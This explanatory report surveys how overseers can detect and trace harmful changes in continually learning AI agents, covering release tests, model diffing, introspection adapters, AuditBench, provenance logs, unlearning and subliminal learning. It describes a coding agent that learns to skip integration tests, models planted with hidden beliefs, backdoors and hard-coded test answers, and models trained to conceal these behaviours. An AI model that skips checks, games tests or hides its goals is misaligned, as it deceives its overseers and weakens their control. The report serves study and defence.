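Ma and Wu tried both rules in a simulator where an agent learns to push objects the right distance. Each rule could use up to 2,000 trial runs per update. On the same stream of 256 updates, the first rule admitted none and the paired rule admitted 31.6%. The table shows what happened when each rule's decisions affected what the agent learned next.

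| Rule | Updates adopted | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% |
| Train on the new task only, no test | 100% | 28.1% |
| Train with replay, no test | 100% | 100% |
| First rule | 0% | 31.4% |
| Paired rule | 37.1% | 59.6% |

The paired rule never accepted an update that broke its conditions, but it missed 60.4% of the chances to adopt a good one. Replay without a test learned better and forgot nothing. But the simulator is extremely simple. Each task takes one action, and one of the proposed updates always leaves the old skills untouched. A language model's updates will probably cause more disagreements, which makes testing take more resources.

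The number of pairs needed also rises with time, because a guarantee that covers all future updates has to allow a smaller chance of error at later ones. By the same formula, it grows from 117 on the first night to 347 on night 365. Even the first night's three comparisons take at least 702 runs. If each run included the forty-minute integration suite, they would take 468 hours in total, and the company would need to do about sixty runs at once to finish in eight hours.

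An overseer should therefore check how many good updates a release test has blocked, as well as how many bad ones it has let through. A test that blocks every update lets no bad ones through, but the company may be tempted to switch it off.

### Testing the path as well as the version

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that nobody can fully retest a general-purpose system after every step when it learns separately for each user. They propose studying the whole path a system's behaviour takes as it gains experience.

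Before release, evaluators would run copies of the system through long simulated histories in a sandbox, pausing the learning at intervals to measure what each copy can do and tends to do. For the coding agent, they might run fifty copies through a simulated year with different users, some patient and some always in a hurry, and test every copy once a month. They would then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how an agent's behaviour will change, based on its current state and the sessions it is likely to have next. The monitor would also estimate how uncertain each forecast is.

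Pacchiardi and colleagues point out two obstacles, both from the study of dynamical systems. Tiny differences in experience might grow until forecasts become useless, as happens with long-range weather forecasts. The system might also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour it settles into depending on where it starts. For example, an agent may settle into always running the test suite if its user objects the first time it skips a test, but if the user approves, the agent's own logs may reinforce skipping until it never runs the suite. A sandbox that simulated only users who object would miss the second outcome.

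How often this happens in real systems is an open question, but the driving experiments suggest that training order can matter a great deal. Li, Mao and colleagues trained one planner's adapter on the seven groups of scenes in one order and then in reverse. The final scores were 0.318 and 0.776 respectively, compared with 0.823 before any updates.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend first testing paths in today's memory systems, then designing learning methods that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update, which brings two different states closer together. The one-weight example works this way, because each later night halves the effect of Tuesday's lesson. Such a system gradually loses false lessons if later sessions are sound, but it also loses true ones unless later sessions repeat them. Other options are a gate on each change and a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses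 learning when a measurement crosses a limit. Their position paper doesn't yet offer a monitor that works on an agent with changing weights.

### Laws for products that change

The EU's AI Act has a rule for AI systems that keep learning, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in some products. It usually wouldn't cover a coding agent. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Changes through continued learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance, at the time of the first assessment. Recital 128 adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

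Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a modification is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Learning has to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so providers have a reason to describe the expected changes broadly to reduce the need for later assessments.

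It is not always clear whether routine retraining counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr describes a retailer that retrains its hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, which might slightly shift its accuracy for different groups of people. He also describes a hospital whose risk-scoring system becomes more accurate after a planned update, while a separate alarm system that relies on its scores gets worse. Neither hospital system has necessarily been substantially modified, although the combination has changed. In June 2026, the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

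EU product guidance lets a provider skip repeat tests of anything a modification didn't affect. That works for a machine with a new motor, but after a weight update it is hard to know which tests to skip, because even training on harmless mathematics can weaken a model's refusals.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, amended the Act to postpone them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

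The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but changes outside the plan may need one.

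Both systems work only if a provider can say in advance what will change. A plan for the coding agent might allow it to learn a project's naming conventions but forbid it from changing which checks it runs before a merge. Someone would still have to test every night whether those checks had changed.

The law also has to settle who pays when a changed model causes harm. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but may have had no means of noticing it. The developer knows the most about such risks but no longer controls the model. The software company falls between the two in knowledge and control.

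Wilf-Townsend argues that regulation currently benefits from AI laboratories having both expertise and control, and that learning after release would separate the two. This worry is weaker when a company hosts the agent, runs the nightly training and keeps the checkpoints, because the company can still test and reverse each update. It is much stronger when users train copies on their own machines. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies, which would raise privacy problems. For example, explaining a change in a coding agent's behaviour might require access to the user's private code and conversations.

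## Reading the difference between two versions of a model

An overseer who has the weights from before and after Tuesday night's update can also compare them directly, without deciding in advance what to test for.

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight diff, which records everything the update changed, apart from rounding. But the diff doesn't explain how the model's behavior changed, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the other weights and the input. Take a tiny network whose output is a × b × x, where x is the input and a and b are weights. Suppose training raises a by 0.1. If b is 50, the output rises by 5 when x is 1 but doesn't change when x is 0. If b is 0, the output doesn't change for any x. The same dependence exists in a language model with billions of weights, where the input is text. Lessons learned in the same nightly update also share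 weights.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) condenses the diff with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix of differences into separate directions and ranks them by size. It keeps the top k directions from each of two matrices in every layer, then monitors how strongly they are active while the model runs. With k at 20 and 32 layers, that leaves 1,280 directions, and a person would still have to guess what each one means from the inputs that activate it.

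Most research on comparing models, known as model diffing, instead runs both versions on the same text and compares what they compute or write.

### Differences in hidden states

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare hidden states, which researchers also call activations. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs both models and some ordinary text, but not the training data:

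1. Both models process the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary text.
2. At the middle layer, the program subtracts the old model's hidden state from the new one's and averages the result over all samples, separately for each of the five positions.
3. It turns each average difference into words. One way is to insert the difference into a prompt that repeats words, so that the model writes out the word closest to the inserted numbers.
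4. It also adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the new model's hidden states while the model answers 20 unrelated requests. This exaggerates whatever the update added.

One test model had learned invented facts about baking cakes. The difference between this model and its earlier version translated into words such as "culinary" and "masterful", even though the sample text was unrelated to cakes. When the program added the enlarged difference and prompted the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model described a way to bake cakes.

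Minder and colleagues tested how useful this is on 33 models of 1 to 32 billion weights, each with one planted topic or behaviour. They gave the words and the exaggerated answers to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions. The agent then described what the model had been trained on, and a grading model scored the description from 1 to 5. The descriptions scored at least 2 for 91% of the models and at least 4 for 30%. An agent that could only chat with the two versions, but had 50 prompts instead of five, scored at least 2 for 39% and at least 4 for 1%.

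A grade of 2 is easy to get. For the models with false facts, an answer only had to identify the general topic, not any of the facts. "It trained on something about software testing" would probably get a 2, even though it would be true of the coding agent on most nights.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by favoring cakes in every context. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from the new models' hidden states, predictions on the training data got worse for all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary text got better for two.

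If that explanation is right, more varied training data should leave weaker traces, and it did. Adding just one part ordinary text to ten parts false facts reduced the traces substantially. With equal parts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Mixing the data also made one of the three models learn the false facts less well, but the other two lost much less. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

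This is awkward for an agent that trains every night, because replay mixes older data into each update and makes the update harder to read with this method. The new examples are varied too. If twenty sessions yield twenty examples each, Tuesday's false lesson accounts for 20 of the 400, and replay dilutes it further. The 400 examples share only their source, one user's code, so the method would most likely return the programming language and a few module names.

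More elaborate methods learn a dictionary of directions that both models share and look for entries that differ between them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to narrow training and was tested on ten models with planted behaviours. It isolated directions that caused the new behaviour and performed about as well as methods that don't use such dictionaries. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is hard to establish that an entry found in the new model comes from the fine-tuning.

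A much simpler method is to have a language model describe how the behaviour of two models differs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that this performed about as well as a dictionary method and usually produced more abstract descriptions. For the coding agent, "finishes tasks with fewer checks" would be more useful than a list of words.

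### Tokens whose scores rose

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look only at the models' outputs. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. For a token v after a text x, the program computes

Δ(v, x) = new model's logit for v − old model's logit for v

Within one context, the tokens with the largest Δ are the ones whose probability has grown by the largest factor. The program uses the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 samples of web text, for a total of 30,000 contexts. For each context, it lists the 100 tokens with the largest Δ. It then counts how many lists each token appears in and outputs a ranking of the most frequent tokens.

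Diff Mining counts a token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, even if the token never appears in the model's answers. This may be why it works better than the Activation Difference Lens on models trained on mixed data. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained on the false cake facts mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and the agent wrote better descriptions with it. The comparison covered one model and one topic.

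A single ranking mixes everything the model learned. To separate the topics, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation. The program puts the increases in a table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, and W gives the amount of each topic in each context. No entry can be negative, so topics can add up but never cancel. Here is an invented example with three contexts:

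| Context | "migration" | "schema" | "merge" | "done" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two topics reproduce this table exactly. One is (4, 2, 0, 0), about databases, and the other is (0, 0, 3, 3), about finishing a task. Context 3 is half of the database topic plus a third of the finishing topic.

Kocher and colleagues applied the factorisation to a model that had learned false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. Of the five topics the factorisation produced, one was about professional baking, in English and Chinese, and another was about code but also included "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

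The test closest to a night's worth of lessons used a version of Llama 3.3 70B in which researchers had planted 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The researchers had also trained the model to hide these beliefs. Tokens near the top of the ranking matched at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even when it is unsuitable. The list of planted beliefs made the matches obvious. Without it, a reader would see "chocolate", "aluminum", "Kotlin" and "decimal" among digits and words like "for" and "with", and would have to work out what the model believed about any of them.

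Tuesday's lesson poses a further problem because it teaches the agent to leave something out. The method counts tokens that became more likely, but this lesson makes the tokens that start the integration suite less likely. An overseer could swap the two models to list the tokens that became less likely. Related words may also reveal the lesson. In one test, a model had learned never to say the word "smile", and the ranking included "photos" and "selfies".

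The choice of text matters as well. With Spanish or multilingual text, the method picked up colour words, which matched a planted belief about answers in Spanish. Random web pages contain few moments when an agent is about to merge code, so old session logs cut off just before a merge would work much better. The overseer could then see how much less likely the integration command had become without running the forty-minute suite. But to choose those logs, they must already have more or less named the behaviour they are looking for, as they would for a release test.

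### Models trained to describe their own changes

A list of words still leaves the interpretation to the reader. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to put the change into a sentence. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts by making thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known change. It then trains a single adapter A that works on all of them. With A attached, version M_i should answer a question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?", with the known answer y_i:

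loss = average over i of −ln P( y_i | q, version M_i with adapter A )

The overseer then attaches the finished adapter to a new version and asks the same question.

In the main test, each version tended to bring up one hidden topic, but only if the user's message began with a certain three-digit code. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 versions, trained the adapter on all but 100 and tested it on those. A grading model scored how well each answer matched the real topic, from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when they asked the model without it, so the adapter found the topic without being given the code. In a second test, each version had trained on 100 news stories about one event, and a separate adapter that had to supply the headline scored 4.22.

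However, the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news versions, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topics. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 right on any of five models. That failure matters for the coding agent because a code that switches a behaviour on is a condition, and Tuesday's lesson is false without its condition. An adapter might report that the agent skips integration tests but not when it skips them.

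In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome the poor transfer by training on more varied behaviour. They trained one adapter on about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with behaviours such as adding mistakes when a user asks for a spelling correction. They then trained it to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones. When asked 100 general questions, the model with 52 false beliefs revealed 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. The model never reported that its overall aim was to please reward models.

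Diff Mining and the introspection adapter each found roughly a third of the beliefs in a model that had learned dozens of things at once. Researchers had planted those beliefs with synthetic documents and demonstrations. A lesson learned from twenty examples would probably be harder to find.

### AuditBench

To compare such tools fairly, researchers need many models whose faults they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. One of these behaviours resembles the coding agent's fault. When the model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that just returns the answers the tests expect, and presents this as a complete solution.

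Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from demonstrations and two from documents describing it. All of them then went through one of two kinds of training that discourages confession. An investigating agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and finally makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any of the guesses is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with every tool. These are some of the results:

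| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changes to hidden states meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Many invented openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Many completions of plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools use a second model to produce a wide variety of prompts, and none reads the internals of the model being tested. On the same benchmark, Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the model's internals. The adapter's lead is less certain than it looks, because plain-text completion reached 58.0% in Sheshadri and colleagues' own results.

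Tools could also produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. On the models that cheat on programming tests, a dictionary method identified features related to the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The success rate depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents, the easiest group, and 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations, the hardest. The coding agent's rewritten examples are also demonstrations, but nobody has trained the agent to hide anything, and many of the AuditBench models readily confessed their behaviour before they were trained to hide it.

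### Changes that nobody planted

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely. Nearly all the results so far share this weakness, because someone chose one or more behaviours and trained them in. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked for side effects instead. They downloaded 213 adapters for Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B that other people had made for their own purposes. They gave each adapted model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and measured how much its compliance rose or fell relative to the original model.

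They then trained introspection adapters to report these shifts, such as a model becoming slightly riskier on fraud. Their own design, DAIA, receives the original model's output and the downloaded adapter's contribution as separate inputs at each layer, so it can identify what the fine-tuning added. This works only if the fine-tuning is still a separate adapter, not merged into the weights.

The table shows an average of several accuracy measures, where 100 is perfect. In the right column, both the models and the categories were new to the adapter.

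| Method | New models, familiar categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9 | 14.9 |
| Simple classifier on hidden states | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 51.9 | 35.3 |
| DAIA | 52.1 | 41.3 |

These scores are much weaker than 4.76 out of 5. The ordinary adapter barely beat a fixed answer when everything was new, and asking the model directly did worse than the fixed answer. Still, DAIA detected something about unintended changes in models that other people had trained for unrelated reasons. The 13 categories cover only harmful requests, so they would not include skipped integration tests. An overseer would need to train the adapter on changes in working habits, and someone would first have to measure those habits in a few hundred models.

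### False alarms and invented lessons

A self-description can also be wrong, and a fluent wrong answer may waste more time than no answer. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter often generates descriptions of behaviours from its own training set when the model has none of them, especially when it is applied to the original model.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a planted behaviour and one control without. With the adapter attached, 59% of all answers described a behaviour that the model didn't have. Accuracy also varied widely between similar behaviours. The adapter was right on every prompt for a model that slips French phrases into its answers, but on none for a model that switches to French altogether.

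Their alternative, SAR, trains a new adapter for each model it examines, using that model's own training data. It first computes the average difference between the model's hidden states on the training data and on neutral requests. It then trains the adapter so that the hidden states keep some of this difference while the model answers questions about itself. An extra penalty stops the model from performing a behaviour, such as answering in French, when it should be describing it. SAR reduced the share of invented behaviours to 29%. Human raters who checked the grading estimated a 1.3- to 1.7-fold improvement. SAR found every planted behaviour on at least some prompts, but a company that has deleted the training data can't use it.

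Even a much better tool would raise many false alarms over a year. Suppose one nightly update in a hundred teaches the model something harmful, and a check catches 60% of those updates and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In 365 nights, it would catch about two bad updates and raise about 36 false alarms. An overseer would have to test each report by running both versions on suitable tasks. This is practical when the report is as specific as "I close tickets without running slow tests", but much harder when it is as vague as "I am sometimes less careful".

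Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for fictional characters with particular preferences. After enough training, some models could also describe those preferences accurately, although nobody had trained them to. In these models, the parts that mattered for making a choice overlapped more with the parts that mattered for describing it. An overseer might one day use such overlap to check whether a model's self-description reflects what it really does, but so far the evidence comes from a controlled setting with simple preferences.

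### Last night's version or the original

Every comparison uses the older version as its baseline. If Wednesday morning's check misses Tuesday's lesson, Wednesday's weights become the baseline for the next night, and the difference between Wednesday and Thursday contains nothing about that lesson. Shenoy and colleagues tested something similar with two AuditBench behaviours, one of them the cheating on programming tests. Their adapter reported the behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when it was new, but in 8% to 10% when the model they built the adapter from already had it.

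Comparing with the original model avoids this, provided the original is sound. It also suits the self-description methods. An adapter works only on versions of one particular model, and making a new adapter every night would require hundreds of fine-tuned models each time. It is unknown whether an adapter still works on a model 200 updates away from the original.

An older reference makes a particular lesson harder to pick out, because the difference includes everything the agent has learned since then. Minder and colleagues compared the final version of two models, on five of their false-fact topics, with the raw model from before chat training. The agent interpreting the difference did about as well as with the nearer reference, although the traces were weaker. But the false facts were the last thing those models had learned, and they came from a large and uniform set of documents. That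 is very different from a lesson learned in one day and followed by months of varied sessions.

Suppose a check measures the log-odds that the agent skips the integration tests, and unrelated lessons shift this figure up or down at random by about 0.2 a night. If the shifts are independent, they partly cancel, and their typical total after n nights is about 0.2 × √n.

| Change in log-odds | After 1 night | After 64 nights |
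|---|---|---|
| One false lesson on the first night | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Steady drift of 0.05 a night | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| Typical size of unrelated changes | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The single false lesson is easy to see the next morning, when it is five times the size of the unrelated changes, but two months later it can no longer be told apart from them. The steady drift is easier to see over a longer period. If the agent starts out skipping the tests 5% of the time, one night of drift raises this to 5.2%, which is too small a change to detect in a nightly comparison, but after 64 nights the rate is 56%.

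Self-descriptions may be even less sensitive to gradual change. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved five checkpoints while a model was learning to answer in French whenever it saw a certain marker. They scored how well each checkpoint had learned this on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained a separate SAR adapter for each. At a score of 0.26, the behaviour was already measurable, but at most 8% of the prompts produced a correct report. More than half did at scores of 0.70 and above. An agent that is gradually learning to skip tests could already be skipping them noticeably often before it reports doing so.

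An overseer could therefore compare each new version with the original and with several older versions, say from 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 nights earlier. This could reveal both sudden changes and slow drift, but it would take about six times as many comparisons and produce more false alarms. None of the tests described here used a model that had been updated repeatedly over months, so how well this would work on a real agent is unknown.

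## Keeping the source memories after consolidation

Comparing two versions of a model can show that a nightly update changed the agent, but not which session caused the change. To find that session, the overseer needs the source memories, meaning the original episodes and any notes or training examples made from them. They take up little storage. Twenty sessions of 100,000 tokens each come to about 8 megabytes of text a night, or 3 gigabytes a year, which is less than one checkpoint of a model with eight billion weights.

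With these records, an overseer can read the lessons the agent may have learned, though training may have missed some. The overseer can also repeat an update, with or without a suspect session, to measure what that session contributed. If someone asks the company to delete their data, the company can retrain on everything else. A system like CLAM already has part of what this requires, because it keeps its sessions for retrieval.

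### What to log

A list of the examples used in each update is enough to repeat the training, but tracing a behaviour also requires a link from each example to whatever produced it.

| Record | For Tuesday's lesson | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original sessions | The commands, the hurried reply and the demonstration | Nobody can tell why the lesson is false |
| Every version of each note, with its session number | The agent's note and any merged or shortened copies | Copies survive when someone deletes the note |
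| Generated examples | The twenty examples made from the session | Nobody can see what the agent trained on |
| The origin of each example | The weights, prompt, notes and random seed used to generate it | An example about another task may have been written with Tuesday's note in the context |
| Scores and selection decisions | The approval that counted as a success | Nobody can tell why the program chose the session |
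| Order of the examples, and training seeds | Where the twenty examples fell among the night's 400 | Repeating the update gives different weights |

The order of training examples matters even in a model with one weight, w. Suppose each example moves w halfway towards the value that fits it best. Starting from 0, an example that fits best at 4 followed by one that fits best at 0 leaves w at 1, while the reverse order leaves it at 2.

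The seed used to generate the examples can matter more than the one used in training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a model with the same recipe but different seeds, then asked each to continue lists of numbers. The share of answers that passed a simple format check ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, so the same recipe could have produced a tiny training file or a large one. Saving the generated text is safer than saving only the seed, because a software update can change what a seed produces.

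### Tracing the false lesson

Suppose the user complains on Friday about the skipped tests. Saved checkpoints show that Monday night's version runs the integration suite and Tuesday night's doesn't. The log for Tuesday night lists 20 sessions and 400 examples. A search for "integration tests" finds the agent's note in session 14, along with the user's reply and the demonstration. The session number is linked to 20 examples, none of which mentions the demonstration.

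So far, session 14 is only a plausible suspect. To test it, the company goes back to Monday night's checkpoint and repeats the update without that session:

effect of session 14 = skip rate after training on all sessions − skip rate after training on all except session 14

This is leave-one-out retraining. The company would train five copies of each version with different seeds and give every copy ten payment tasks. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

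| Version | Tasks closed without the integration suite |
|---|---|
| Monday night's checkpoint | 2 of 50 |
| Retrained on all 20 sessions | 41 of 50 |
| Retrained without session 14 | 3 of 50 |
| Retrained without some other session | 39 of 50 |

The effect of session 14 would be 76 percentage points. The last row is a control, because removing any session leaves fewer examples, and that alone can change the result. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave a model a habit of superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained a new copy on the previous copy's outputs. The habit grew stronger in two runs that started from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth round.

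If the nightly update uses context distillation, the company would have to leave out the twenty examples and also regenerate the examples for the other nineteen sessions without Tuesday's note. The teacher may have had the note in its context when it wrote them.

The company could also keep session 14 and put the missing condition back into its examples. If the retrained agent then skips the suite only when a demonstration is minutes away, the error came from rewriting the session into examples, and the agent can keep whatever else it learned from the session.

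### Later nights and repeated lessons

If one update takes an hour on one processor, the fifteen retrained copies in the table take fifteen hours. Older lessons take longer to correct, because correcting a lesson from night k on night n means repeating n − k + 1 updates. If a fault is found 100 nights later, producing one corrected version takes about 100 hours. With 20 sessions a night, measuring the effect of every session in a year would require 7,300 separate corrections averaging 183 updates each, which would take about 1.3 million hours, or 150 years, on one processor.

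Later sessions are also a problem, because Wednesday's and Thursday's logs contain more skipped tests, and repeating those nights' training could bring the false lesson back. Leaving those sessions out would also discard their true lessons. The company could rerun the same tasks with the corrected agent, but it can't find out how the user would have replied.

Leave-one-out retraining can give the wrong answer when more than one session teaches the same lesson. Suppose two sessions each contain a hurried approval, and either one is enough to teach the agent to skip the suite. The agent skips it 5% of the time if it trains on neither session, and 80% of the time if it trains on one or both. Leaving out just one session doesn't change the rate, so each appears to have no effect, although leaving out both lowers the rate by 75 percentage points.

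One remedy is to compute each session's Shapley value, which is its average contribution when the sessions are added one at a time in every possible order. Whichever of the two sessions comes first adds 75 points and the other adds none, so each gets 37.5. With 20 sessions, this would mean training on about a million combinations, so in practice an overseer would search for sessions that teach the same lesson and leave them all out together. Such groups seem to be common, given that the IBM agent recorded one lesson five times.

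### Estimating which examples mattered

Training-data attribution tries to estimate an example's effect without retraining. One common method uses gradients. Let c be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-odds of skipping the tests, and let ℓ be the loss on one example. A training step changes the weights by −η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate, so to a first approximation it changes the behaviour by

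Δc ≈ −η ∇c · ∇ℓ

If a model has two weights, with ∇c = (2, 1), ∇ℓ = (−3, 1) and η = 0.1, the dot product is −5, and one gradient step on the example raises c by 0.5.

The formula covers one step from one set of weights, whereas training takes many steps and each one changes the gradients. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how well a simple score predicts both kinds of effect. They trained models on lists of numbers written by a teacher whose prompt gave it a bias, such as a love of owls. An example's score was

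score = ln P(example | biased prompt) − average ln P(example | neutral prompt)

For single examples, the correlation between the score and the measured effect of one training step was only 0.05 to 0.27. The examples were then sorted by score into ten groups, and a separate model was trained on each. The correlation between a group's average score and the model's drift towards the bias after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. Some increase is expected because averaging over a group removes much of the noise. Each correlation is also based on only ten models.

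For the coding agent, someone would first have to suspect a lesson, such as "This user does not mind skipped integration tests", and use it as the biased prompt. A program would compute how much more likely that sentence makes each of the 400 examples. This takes minutes and might rank session 14 near the top, even though its examples never state the lesson. The company could then test the highest-scoring sessions by retraining without them.

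### Exact and approximate removal

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Removal is exact if the resulting model matches one trained without those data, apart from random variation between runs. The surest method is to return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the data and repeat the later training without them. Abdullah X's bit-for-bit rerun suggests that the main difficulties are keeping complete records and paying for the computation. A company can lower the cost by training a separate adapter for each project from the same base model, since it then has to retrain only the adapter that used the data.

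Approximate methods adjust the current weights instead. A typical one raises the loss on the data to be forgotten while keeping it low on other data:

loss = loss on retained data − λ × loss on data to forget

This takes much less computation, but the model may only have learned to stop giving the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten. When the researchers stored the same weights with four bits each, a common way to make a model smaller, that rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often reversed it. For example, if a weight moves from 0.62 to 0.58 and the program rounds to the nearest 0.2, both values become 0.6.

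Further training can bring knowledge back too. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger removed a set of unrelated facts from a model and then retrained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the others returned to 88% of the original level. An agent that trains every night could recover a removed lesson in a similar way. However, these facts came from the model's original training. Deeb and Roger suggest that information from later fine-tuning is easier to remove, so the risk may be lower for lessons the agent learned that way.

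### Traits that travel through unrelated data

So far, the overseer has been able to recognise the relevant episodes or at least name the lesson. Subliminal learning shows how both could fail. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in *Nature* in April 2026, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. A system prompt told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls.
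2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and a program discarded any answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the prompt.
4. The researchers asked the student for its favourite animal.

GPT-4.1 nano chose the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. A control student was trained on numbers from a teacher that did not have the prompt. The effect also appeared with other animals and trees, with code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and with teachers that had learned harmful behaviour.

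The student normally had to start from the same model as the teacher, or a very similar one. Vo and colleagues summarise a proof from the *Nature* paper that helps explain this. If both start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't increase the student's loss on the teacher's own training objective.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment independently. Their most striking result came from teachers that liked a particular politician. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that liked him. Reading the data wouldn't have helped. When they trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's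 numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Nature Asia notes that the traits in the original paper were simple. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex behaviour can transfer too. In one experiment, accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another, students trained only on numbers acquired a backdoor, a behaviour tied to an arbitrary condition, and tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes.

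Subliminal learning also makes behaviour harder to trace. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how a teacher with one preference changed a student's probabilities for 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer's probability rose more than that of the teacher's preferred answer. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Similarly, a lesson about integration tests might show up mainly as fewer code reviews, and the overseer would wrongly search the records for lessons about code reviews.

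### How fragile the effect is

Subliminal learning fails in many set-ups. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral 8B, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favored those animals.

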